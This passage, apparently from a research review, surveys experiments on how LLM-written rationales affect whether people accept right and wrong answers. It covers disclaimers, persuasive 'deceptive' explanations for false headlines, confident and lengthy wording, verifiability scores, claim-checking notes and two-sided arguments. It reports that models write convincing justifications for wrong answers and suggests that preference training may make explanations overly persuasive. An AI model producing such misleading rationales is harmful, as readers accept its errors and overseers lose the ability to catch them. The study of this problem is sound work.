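They tested none of these remedies on people. They also did not repeat the trust study with the reviewer switched on, so it is unknown whether withholding rationales restores trust, or whether that trust would be deserved.

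### Disclaimers and other warnings

Disclaimers have had mixed results elsewhere. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two logic questions from the US law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that could be right or wrong, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer urging them to verify it, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or reworded to guide them without stating the answer.

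The warnings made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally less likely to follow right advice too. Only the disclaimer improved people's ability to choose between the advice and their own judgement, and only on the logic questions. There were just two logic questions, so the benefit may depend on those particular questions. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after deciding correctly.

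The disclaimer in this experiment was the same for right and wrong advice, so it couldn't show people which advice to doubt. A disclaimer that appears only when a reviewer disagrees could be more useful, as long as the reviewer doesn't object to too many right answers. Specific signs of trouble do seem to help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves.

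### Withholding an answer because its explanation is poor

The reviewer that Mishra and colleagues propose never reads the rationale. If both models answer *being employed*, the system will print the claim that employers have to hire everyone who applies, should GPT-3.5 happen to write it. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, base the decision on the explanation instead. Their system gives each explanation a quality score φ and compares it with a threshold τ:

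output = nothing, if φ < τ

output = prediction and explanation, if φ ≥ τ

Here the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the decision to a person. A classifier learns to score explanations from examples that combine people's judgements with automatic measures of faithfulness and stability (whether the same prediction keeps getting similar explanations). Raising the threshold τ filters out more poor explanations but leaves people more cases to decide. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting τ based on how many cases those people can handle.

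Tests on five datasets measured how often the method scored a good explanation above a poor one, where chance is 50%. It did so between 67% and 99% of the time. The usual alternative is to withhold predictions the model is unsure about. On a dataset about detecting sleep from brain activity, scoring explanations by the model's confidence in its predictions put the good one first only 24% of the time, so the more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. A system that checks only for doubt about the answer will evidently miss many bad explanations.

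These explanations were numerical scores for the features behind a prediction. The researchers simulated the human judgements in the five tests. A version for free-text rationales would need a usable measure of faithfulness, and how to measure faithfulness is still in dispute. It would also have to avoid rewarding rationales for being persuasive, which a filter trained on people's approval might do.

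## Do rationales lead people to accept wrong answers?

A rationale usually makes people more likely to accept an answer, including a wrong one. This effect is easy to miss when people can spot the errors themselves, as in the trust study by Mishra and colleagues. Most experiments on acceptance use harder questions, where people have little besides the model's response to help them judge the answer.

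### Explanations compared with Wikipedia passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowd-workers judge whether claims were true or false. Other crowd-workers had written the claims from Wikipedia, aiming to fool people. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true.

The researchers split the participants into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system found. The third instead saw a short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote from those paragraphs, including its verdict on the claim. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth read arguments for both sides. These arguments reduced overreliance but made people less accurate when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right.

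ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged the claims correctly.

| Help | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People were right about 74% of the claims with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with no help. They took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people with explanations accepted about two thirds of its verdicts, so they did worse than people with no help and worse than chance.

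Compared with passages, explanations raised people's accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 points when ChatGPT was wrong. At those rates, explanations give better overall accuracy once the model is right more than about 70% of the time (19/27). Current models are more accurate than GPT-3.5, so explanations would probably compare more favourably with passages today. Readers might still accept most of the remaining wrong answers, and a good overall score would hide this.

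People who accepted wrong explanations often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic. Those who rejected wrong explanations had most often noticed a contradiction (40.7% of cases). For example, ChatGPT called false the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

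It isn't clear how much of the damage came from the explanations, because each one included a verdict and no group saw the verdict alone. People who know nothing about a topic might follow a verdict of "false" just as readily with no explanation.

### Sixteen people with ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024, before running a large experiment that separated the answer from the explanation. The participants, whose knowledge of language models varied, each answered three questions over a video call while thinking aloud. The questions included whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants could ask ChatGPT as many follow-up questions as they liked and open any sources it gave, but they couldn't search the web themselves.

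ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13, and they agreed with it in 9 of those. They were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) as when they accepted a right one (5.97). The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but participants seemed much more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

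Participants then tried the questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or say why it might be wrong. They kept their first answer in 44 of 47 cases and corrected a wrong answer in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Further conversation thus often made people more confident without making them more accurate.

Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and they had checked sources in seven of these cases. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until a source revealed the mistake. Participants also became suspicious when ChatGPT contradicted itself, such as by saying that Paris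 had hosted the Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that both had hosted twice.

Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations showed, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Some got this impression from the step-by-step form, and others from the sources. A few participants with more technical knowledge disagreed. One said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". People who mistake a rationale for a record of the model's reasoning may give it more weight than it deserves.

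### The same answer with and without an explanation

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 people and registered their analysis plan in advance. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from "Theta", an invented AI system. The response gave a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Each person saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. Participants weren't told this and got no feedback.

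The researchers chose the answers first, then prompted ChatGPT to explain why each one was correct, whether or not it was. GPT-3.5 explained QAGNN's predictions in much the same way in the pipeline of Mishra and colleagues.

The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta and how they rated the response's justification on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Theta's response | Agreed, answer right | Agreed, answer wrong | Justification, answer right | Justification, answer wrong |
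|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

When answers came without a rationale, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study answered correctly. Many participants would have given the wrong answer without Theta, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages.

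Without sources, an explanation raised agreement by 11.0 points when Theta was right and by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The regression on accuracy implies that an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing by about 1.9 for right answers (e^0.65) and 1.4 for wrong ones (e^0.35). By a rough calculation, the 4.6-point increase could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when the responses with and without sources are combined, where an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 73.2% to 79.9%.

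The experiment therefore supports the claim that explanations increase overreliance, but the increase is modest. Nearly three quarters of people gave the wrong answer even when Theta gave it without an explanation.

More worryingly, when no sources were given, people rated the explanations for wrong answers about as highly as those for right answers (5.51 and 5.52). Explanations also made people less curious. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, 65.3% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question when they saw only the answer, but 27.6% did when they also saw an explanation. Outside an experiment, such a question might expose the error.

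### Sources and contradictions

Sources had a better effect than explanations. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10.0 points. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of that reduction, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

The links came from Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models, and all led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Broken or irrelevant links would probably help less, and could do harm if people took them as a sign of reliability. Some participants did write that the mere presence of sources made Theta more credible.

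Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Even the people who clicked accepted the wrong answer in almost two thirds of cases. They may have been more careful or suspicious to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole difference in accuracy.

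Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

Kim and colleagues used contradictions that ChatGPT had produced rather than writing their own, so they were comparing three questions with nine others, and people may simply have found the three easier. A firmer test would show people the same explanation with and without the contradictory sentence. Several participants did say they disagreed because of the Brazilian figures, so contradictions probably explain at least part of the difference. Still, more than two thirds of people accepted an answer that its explanation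 contradicted.

### Explanations for false headlines

A second experiment with an answer-only group found a similar pattern for news. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, showed 589 people 20 headlines each. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation from GPT-3.

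The researchers call the explanations for wrong verdicts "deceptive", but GPT-3 could produce them without intending to deceive. It received a headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" and completed the sentence. The researchers then selected the explanations that were most relevant to the headline and least repetitive, so the explanations participants saw were better than GPT-3's average.

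A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or a little over 40%, so the verdict again accounted for most of the total effect.

Danry and colleagues also report that explanations for wrong verdicts changed people's ratings more than explanations for right ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They hadn't included this comparison in their registered plan. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason is that ratings had more room to move towards a wrong verdict. Someone who first gives a true headline a 4 out of 5 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. If people's first ratings leaned towards the truth, wrong verdicts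 would produce larger changes even if their explanations were no more persuasive.

Some readers seem to have noticed when an explanation didn't support its verdict. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 defended it by describing a bus tour with a different name, which wouldn't make the headline true even if the tour had taken place. Readers believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the explanation was logically invalid in this way than when it was valid. For true headlines, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Each headline had only one explanation for the wrong verdict, so differences between the headlines may have affected the result.

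Judging explanations can be hard for researchers too. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an earlier version of the study, also used trivia. It counts the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and treats GPT-3's explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, even though flight recorders are orange. The 2025 results cover only headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

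### Longer explanations and more confident wording

If explanations can make people more willing to accept an answer, their length and wording may matter. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both and asked 179 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

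Each answer came in nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence (not sure, somewhat sure or sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. The stated confidence didn't depend on the model's actual confidence, so the text could express certainty about an answer to which the model had assigned a low probability.

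People believed the answers more when the model sounded more confident. They also believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and answers with short explanations more than those with none. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the results would be if there were a real difference than if there were none, and anything above 10 counts as strong evidence. It was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against none. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

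Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations at a shallow level and used length as a cue. The experiment can't establish this, because longer explanations also contain more reasons, which people may have read carefully and found persuasive. To isolate the effect of length, the researchers would have had to add words to an explanation without adding reasons.

Palta and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relationship between an argument's length in words and how much it changed people's ratings. But they didn't vary length on purpose, and their arguments all came from one model with similar prompts, so the lengths may have been too similar for an effect to show.

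The study by Steyvers and colleagues also suggests that deferring to the model was often sensible. In the multiple-choice experiments, people answered after seeing the model's answer, and 82% of their answers matched it. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Few participants knew enough about the subjects to correct the model, even though it was right only about half the time.

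### Arguments about everyday life

Palta and colleagues found that GPT-4o's arguments changed people's ratings of CSQA answers, even though people should be harder to mislead about common sense because they can compare a rationale with their own experience. They ran the same test on 50 questions from Social IQA, a dataset about how people act and feel in social situations. For both datasets, some people read the argument for an answer, some read the argument against it, and some read both. This produced 3,000 ratings on the five-point scale.

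Some of the arguments were rather far-fetched. One CSQA question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the gold answer is *bedroom*. GPT-4o argued against this answer by calling a bedroom "a communal space shared with others in many households".

Seventeen language models rated the same answers. The table shows how the average ratings differed from those given without any argument.

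| Raters and questions | Argument for gold answer | Argument for distractor | Argument against gold answer | Argument against distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, CSQA | −0.44 | +0.45 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
| People, Social IQA | −0.26 | +0.47 | −1.39 | −0.49 |
| OpenAI models, CSQA | +0.25 | +1.03 | −1.74 | −0.76 |
| OpenAI models, Social IQA | +0.26 | +0.88 | −1.70 | −0.74 |
| Other models, CSQA | +0.31 | +0.92 | −1.21 | −0.47 |
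| Other models, Social IQA | +0.42 | +0.82 | −1.09 | −0.45 |

Supporting arguments alone would probably not lead most people to choose the distractor, since the gold answers still scored about one point higher in both datasets. A rationale that also refutes the gold answer could have a larger effect. On CSQA, distractors averaged 2.86 after an argument for them, and gold answers averaged 3.28 after an argument against them, a lead of only 0.42. On Social IQA, the distractors came out slightly ahead, 2.81 to 2.72. These comparisons only estimate the effect of a full rationale, because nobody in the study read both arguments together.

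### Why arguing for a right answer lowered its rating

Arguing for an obvious answer seems to make people doubt it. Palta and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, a principle that people in a conversation should give as much information as the situation requires and no more. An argument that something obvious is plausible breaks this rule. They call this "underselling" and suggest that readers took the argument to mean that the answer was at most plausible, when it was meant to show that the answer was at least plausible.

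The rating scale may have strengthened this effect. Its middle point, 3, was labelled "plausible", while 4 meant "likely" and 5 "very likely". Someone who would otherwise have given an answer a 5 might therefore have given it a 3 after reading an argument that it was plausible. The researchers could have tested this with arguments that called the answer "very likely", but they didn't.

The drop may also have come from a change of raters. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different raters, and the new raters may have used the top and bottom of the scale less, which would also lower the ratings of gold answers and raise those of distractors. A new group that saw no arguments would have shown whether this was the cause.

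Comparisons among the new raters avoid this problem. CSQA distractors averaged 0.90 points higher after an argument for them than after an argument against them, and gold answers averaged 0.63 points higher. On Social IQA, the differences were 0.96 for distractors and 1.12 for gold answers. The direction of the argument clearly mattered, though the size of its effect compared with no argument is less certain.

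The models didn't lower their ratings of gold answers after supporting arguments, perhaps because they didn't draw the inference that Grice's maxim suggests. They also raised their ratings of distractors about twice as much as people did. OpenAI's models reacted more strongly than the others to most of the arguments, especially those against an answer. Palta and colleagues suspect that these models favoured text from GPT-4o, which is also an OpenAI model. Researchers who use models to predict how readers will react to a rationale may therefore misjudge the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction.

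### Why people defer

The experiments give stronger evidence for some causes of overreliance than for others. When researchers change only one feature of a response, they can attribute the result to that feature. Other explanations have weaker evidence because they rely on differences between responses that the researchers didn't control, or on readers' accounts of their own decisions.

| Possible cause | Did researchers vary it? | Evidence |
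|---|---|---|
| Presence of an explanation | Yes | Kim and colleagues; Danry and colleagues |
| Absence of sources | Yes | Kim and colleagues |
| Confident wording | Yes | Steyvers and colleagues |
| Length | Yes, along with the amount of content | Steyvers and colleagues |
| Absence of contradictions | No, it differed between questions | Kim and colleagues |
| Logical validity | No, it differed between headlines | Danry and colleagues |
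| Lack of knowledge | No | Readers' comments to Si and colleagues |
| Fluency | No | Conjecture by Kim and colleagues |

Fluency is the most familiar reason given for why people accept wrong answers, but it has the least direct support. Kim and colleagues suggest that readers who lack time or expertise rely on superficial qualities such as smooth writing. This is plausible, but neither they nor the other researchers compared a fluent explanation with a clumsy one that gave the same reasons. Language models wrote all the explanations, and most of them probably read smoothly whether the answer was right or wrong.

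Readers' lack of knowledge almost certainly matters, but its effect is hard to measure. Si et al. and Kim et al. deliberately chose difficult material, so most of their participants knew little about it. Researchers could test the effect directly by teaching some readers the relevant facts beforehand and comparing them with readers who hadn't learned them. Asking people how much they know is a poor substitute. Steyvers et al. found that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers.

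Danry and colleagues found that people who claimed more knowledge of a headline's topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation. They suggest overconfidence as a reason. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the explanation, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed.

Readers may also have made little effort to check. Si and colleagues found that people spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, and most participants in Kim's experiment ignored the links. Not checking can be reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about a question and expects the model to be right 90% of the time has good reason to accept its answer, and will therefore accept the wrong ones too. They would accept an answer almost as readily without an explanation as with one, which is roughly what Kim and colleagues observed.

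That account can't explain why adding an explanation raised acceptance further, or why longer explanations made people more confident. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may contribute. Developers often train models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so models may learn to write explanations that make their answers more convincing than they should be. The researchers didn't test this, but they could by comparing explanations from the same model before and after that training.

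## Which rationales help readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

A rationale helps readers judge answers only if it widens the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Making them accept more answers of every kind isn't enough. Few of the rationales that researchers have tested widen the gap reliably. The more promising ones add something to the argument for the answer, such as a fact checker's notes, objections to the answer, or comments on every option.

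### Balanced verifiability

Zhu and colleagues use the term error verifiability for how well a rationale lets a reader judge whether an answer is correct. Counting correct judgements is a poor way to measure it, because someone who accepts everything an accurate model produces will usually be right. Their score, balanced verifiability, sorts answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is right and whether the reader judged it correctly without the rationale. It then averages the reader's accuracy with the rationale over the four cells:

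v_bal = ¼ (v_TP + v_FN + v_TN + v_FP)

Without the rationale, the reader accepted the right answers in cell TP and the wrong answers in FP, and rejected the right answers in FN and the wrong answers in TN. Each v is the share of answers in that cell that the reader judges correctly after seeing the rationale.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Its rationales are so persuasive that the reader now accepts every answer.

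| Cell | Answers | Judged correctly with the rationale |
|---|---|---|
| TP: right, accepted without the rationale | 75 | 100% |
| FN: right, rejected without the rationale | 15 | 100% |
| TN: wrong, rejected without the rationale | 4 | 0% |
| FP: wrong, accepted without the rationale | 6 | 0% |

The reader no longer catches any errors, so v_bal is ¼ (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.5, the same as for guessing, even though the reader's overall accuracy rises from 79% to 90%. A reader who ignores the rationales and repeats the earlier verdicts also gets 0.5, scoring 1 in TP and TN and 0 in the other two cells.

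A score above 0.5 doesn't always mean the rationale helped. A reader who judges each answer afresh and is right 80% of the time in every cell has a v_bal of 0.8, even if the rationale is blank. The score is therefore most informative when the same readers judge the same answers with different rationales.

### People and models as readers

Zhu and colleagues used three small language models as readers in most of their experiments. To find out how closely these models resembled human readers, they recruited 19 university students who had passed a test on judging solutions to math problems. The study used 40 competition problems, half of them with wrong answers. Each student judged eight answers without rationales and eight different answers with rationales, and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

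The students were right 83.6% of the time without rationales and 80.9% with them. These percentages match 127 and 123 correct judgements out of 152, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The students could evidently work out many of the problems themselves, so the rationales had little to add. The result is weaker evidence about readers who can't solve the problems.

The models judged only 55.0% of answers correctly when they responded immediately and without a rationale. Letting them reason briefly first raised this to 85.0%, and giving them the rationale instead raised it to 84.8%. In the main experiments, the models reasoned before judging an answer alone but not before judging it with a rationale, because these settings agreed best with the students. The choice is reasonable, but a model may accept a wrong answer it had rejected earlier partly because it didn't reason before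 judging the answer with a rationale. The validation also covered only mathematics, although many of the later results are about factual questions.

### More accurate models

More accurate models generally didn't have higher verifiability. The table gives results for MMLU, the benchmark of academic subjects. The last two columns show how often the readers recognized wrong answers after seeing the rationale.

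| Model | Accuracy | v_bal | Wrong answers recognized, accepted before | Wrong answers recognized, rejected before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 56.3% | 0.654 | 47.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.629 | 32.9% | 65.7% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 62.8% | 0.648 | 32.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 0.639 | 42.6% | 56.8% |
| Grok-4 | 71.6% | 0.539 | 7.3% | 19.8% |
| Llama4-Maverick | 77.1% | 0.590 | 16.6% | 35.3% |
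| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.3% | 0.563 | 5.2% | 27.5% |

In nearly three quarters of the cases where the readers had rejected a wrong answer from DeepSeek-V3, they changed their minds after seeing its rationale. Its rationales may be more persuasive than those of weaker models, but its mistakes are probably also harder to spot, since it gets the easier questions right. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing identical rationales across models, which could help separate these effects.

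The pattern has exceptions, such as Llama4-Maverick, which answered 90.3% of the competition mathematics problems correctly and had the highest verifiability of the seven models there, 0.833. Scores for very accurate models are also unstable. DeepSeek-V3 got only 1.5% of those problems wrong, so half of its score depends on about three problems in a sample of 200. Tulu3.1-8B makes more mistakes, but the paper still reports different scores for it in different places on the same school mathematics benchmark (0.757, 0.788 and 0.839).

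Zhu and colleagues also followed Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B through the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They conclude that this training greatly improved accuracy but didn't consistently improve verifiability. In their detailed results, however, verifiability rose by 0.05 to 0.13 between the raw and finished versions of both models on all four benchmarks.

Nearly all of this gain came from right answers. Training made their rationales easier to recognize as sound, but did little to help readers spot wrong answers. Readers' accuracy rose by 0.14 to 0.27 when averaged over the two cells for right answers, while the change for wrong answers ranged from −0.09 to +0.03.

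Training the models to produce responses that raters prefer seems to have made their errors harder to catch. After this stage of training, readers were less likely to keep rejecting wrong answers, for both models and on all four benchmarks. This fits the suggestion by Steyvers and colleagues that training on preferences teaches models to write overly convincing explanations. But the models also became more accurate at this stage, so their remaining errors may have been harder to catch anyway.

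### Clearer steps and hedged wording

In a study by Zhu and colleagues, rewriting rationales more clearly did not reliably expose their mistakes. Tulu3.1-8B rewrote the rationales as numbered steps, in a formal style, or in simpler and shorter language, without changing the reasoning. On school mathematics, every style lowered verifiability for all three models tested, by up to 0.08. On the other benchmarks, the effects were mixed and ranged from −0.02 to +0.04.

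People seem to like clearer steps but judge answers no better with them. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), 80 people each checked two right and two wrong solutions that a model gave to school mathematics problems. For 37 of them, the solutions were made up of self-contained steps, each with its own goal and premises, and they could click a step to see which earlier steps it relied on. The other 43 saw ordinary step-by-step solutions.

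The structured solutions were rated higher for usefulness (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and ease of use (6.09 against 5.69). But participants judged 62% of them correctly, compared with 68% of the ordinary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the sample sizes for another measure, 13 of the 37 people given structured solutions caught at least one wrong answer, compared with 24 of the 43 others. Schröppel suggests that the structured solutions' length, about three times that of the ordinary ones, may have cancelled out their benefits.

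Another approach is to make a rationale sound less certain when the model's confidence is low. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by three measures of confidence, including the model's own stated confidence, and hedged the rationales for the least confident ones. Hedging all of the rationales or none of them usually worked best, whereas hedging only some should have worked best if the approach were effective. The gain was typically below 0.02. The models' confidence often fails to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, so it is a poor guide to which rationales need a warning.

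### Notes from a fact checker

A model can give readers better warning of errors by comparing several answers to the same question. In a method called reflect-and-rephrase, the model looks for disagreements between a rationale and alternative responses, then rewrites the rationale to point out doubtful steps. The method raised verifiability for all three models on both mathematics benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.08. It didn't reliably help with factual questions, and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, it lowered verifiability for two of the three models. A model that has learned a misconception may well repeat it in every response, so there would be no disagreement to find.

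For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues used an outside checker. Tulu3.1-8B first extracted the individual claims from a rationale. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each one was correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. Tulu then rewrote the rationale with a visible note after every claim that had failed the check. Applied to an invented rationale for the job question, the result might be:

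> The answer is being employed because employers have to hire everyone who applies. (NOTE: Employers usually choose among applicants.)

These notes raised verifiability for all three models on both factual benchmarks, by 0.045 to 0.086 on MMLU and by 0.026 to 0.069 on TruthfulQA. The largest gain was for Llama3.1-8B on MMLU. When the readers had accepted a wrong answer without a rationale, they recognized it as wrong 29.3% of the time with the original rationale and 50.9% of the time with the notes.

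The paper calls the checker an "oracle", which overstates its reliability. The checker is another language model, and it was given the question and the whole response, so it may often have worked out the answer itself. The experiment doesn't show whether checking each claim is better than telling readers that a stronger model disagrees. It also tested the notes only on model readers. The notes will probably help less with commonsense questions, where a rationale for a wrong answer may contain only true facts.

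Another way to give readers outside information is to show them the source. Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers, as did inconsistencies within explanations. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, such as where a study took place. About 30% of the details were wrong. Some participants had the whole article, some had the three paragraphs closest in wording to the answer, and some had only a model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

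The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time compared with the full article. People judged the answers about as well from the paragraphs as from the article, but they caught fewer errors with the explanations. This happened even though the researchers left in the objections the model sometimes generated when told to justify a wrong answer. Irons and colleagues still recommend the full article for more complex checks, where a few paragraphs may leave out something important.

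### Arguments on both sides

A rationale that includes reasons to doubt the answer could help readers who have no source and can't solve the problem themselves. Palod and colleagues tested this with problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Their participants were recent high-school graduates, who knew some science but probably not enough to solve the problems. Each of five groups of 25 people saw DeepSeek R1's answers, either alone or with one of four texts: its reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

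Each participant judged answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

The main measure was false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It can fall without the reader catching any more errors. Someone who accepts 50 of 100 wrong answers and 50 of 100 right ones has a false trust of 50%. If they instead accept 75 of the right answers and the same 50 wrong ones, it drops to 40%.

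The share of wrong answers that people accepted is easier to interpret. Half of the answers were right, so it follows from the share of all answers that people judged correct and the share of right answers that they accepted:

wrong answers accepted = 2 × all answers judged correct − right answers accepted

For the answer alone, this is 2 × 57.3% − 60.9% = 53.7%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
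|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.7% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for it | 75.0% | 57.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 53.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.4% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The paper also gives the share of wrong answers accepted directly, with figures that differ from these by no more than 1.4 points.

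The abstract makes stronger claims than these results support. It calls reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative" because they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. But the traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 3. The abstract also says that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although people with reasoning traces made just as many correct judgements.

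In the introduction, Palod and colleagues make the stronger claim that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. But in the table, false trust is highest for the answer alone. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

The significance tests compare each other group only with the group that saw a two-sided explanation. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided argument as with arguments on both sides (p = 0.017). People who saw the answer alone had lower odds of judging it correctly than those who saw both sides (odds ratio 0.72, p = 0.032). But the two-sided explanation did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong answers compared with the answer alone (p = 0.156) or the reasoning trace (p = 0.139).

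Even the two significant results are fairly weak. They come from regressions that allow for differences between participants and between problems, but in the paper's simpler comparisons of percentages, the intervals for both differences include zero. The study provides stronger evidence that one-sided arguments are riskier than two-sided ones than it does that either kind is better or worse than no explanation.

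Arguments against an answer can also make people doubt it when it is right. For a correct solution to a calculus problem, most of the objections described possible mistakes that were not in the solution, such as forgetting to halve a result. Compared with a one-sided argument, the two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about 10 points and of right answers by about 7. At those rates, it leads to more correct judgements only if the model is right less than about 60% of the time. It may still be worth using with a more accurate model when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

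Two-sided explanations seemed to help mainly participants who said they couldn't solve the problem. In this group, correct judgements rose from 46.7% with the answer alone to 56.7% with both sides. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, correct judgements fell from 80.0% to 61.5%. Both groups are small, especially the second, but an unnecessary list of doubts could plausibly lead people to abandon a correct judgement.

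Participants gave the highest ratings to the riskiest explanation, the one-sided argument. They said it helped them understand how the model reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 72.4% for the two-sided explanation and 56.5% for the reasoning trace. Yet the trace was the only one of the three that R1 had produced while working out its answer.

### A large benefit on law school admission questions

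An ordinary explanation from a model sometimes helps people a great deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 science and engineering students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The students saw ChatGPT-5's predicted answer to each question before choosing their own. The researchers picked the questions so that six predictions were right and four were wrong.

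One group of 20 saw only the model's predictions. The other groups also saw either the model's explanations, explanations based on a commercial preparation guide, or the probability the model gave each option. In the table, a wrong prediction counts as corrected only if the student chose the right answer, not another wrong option.

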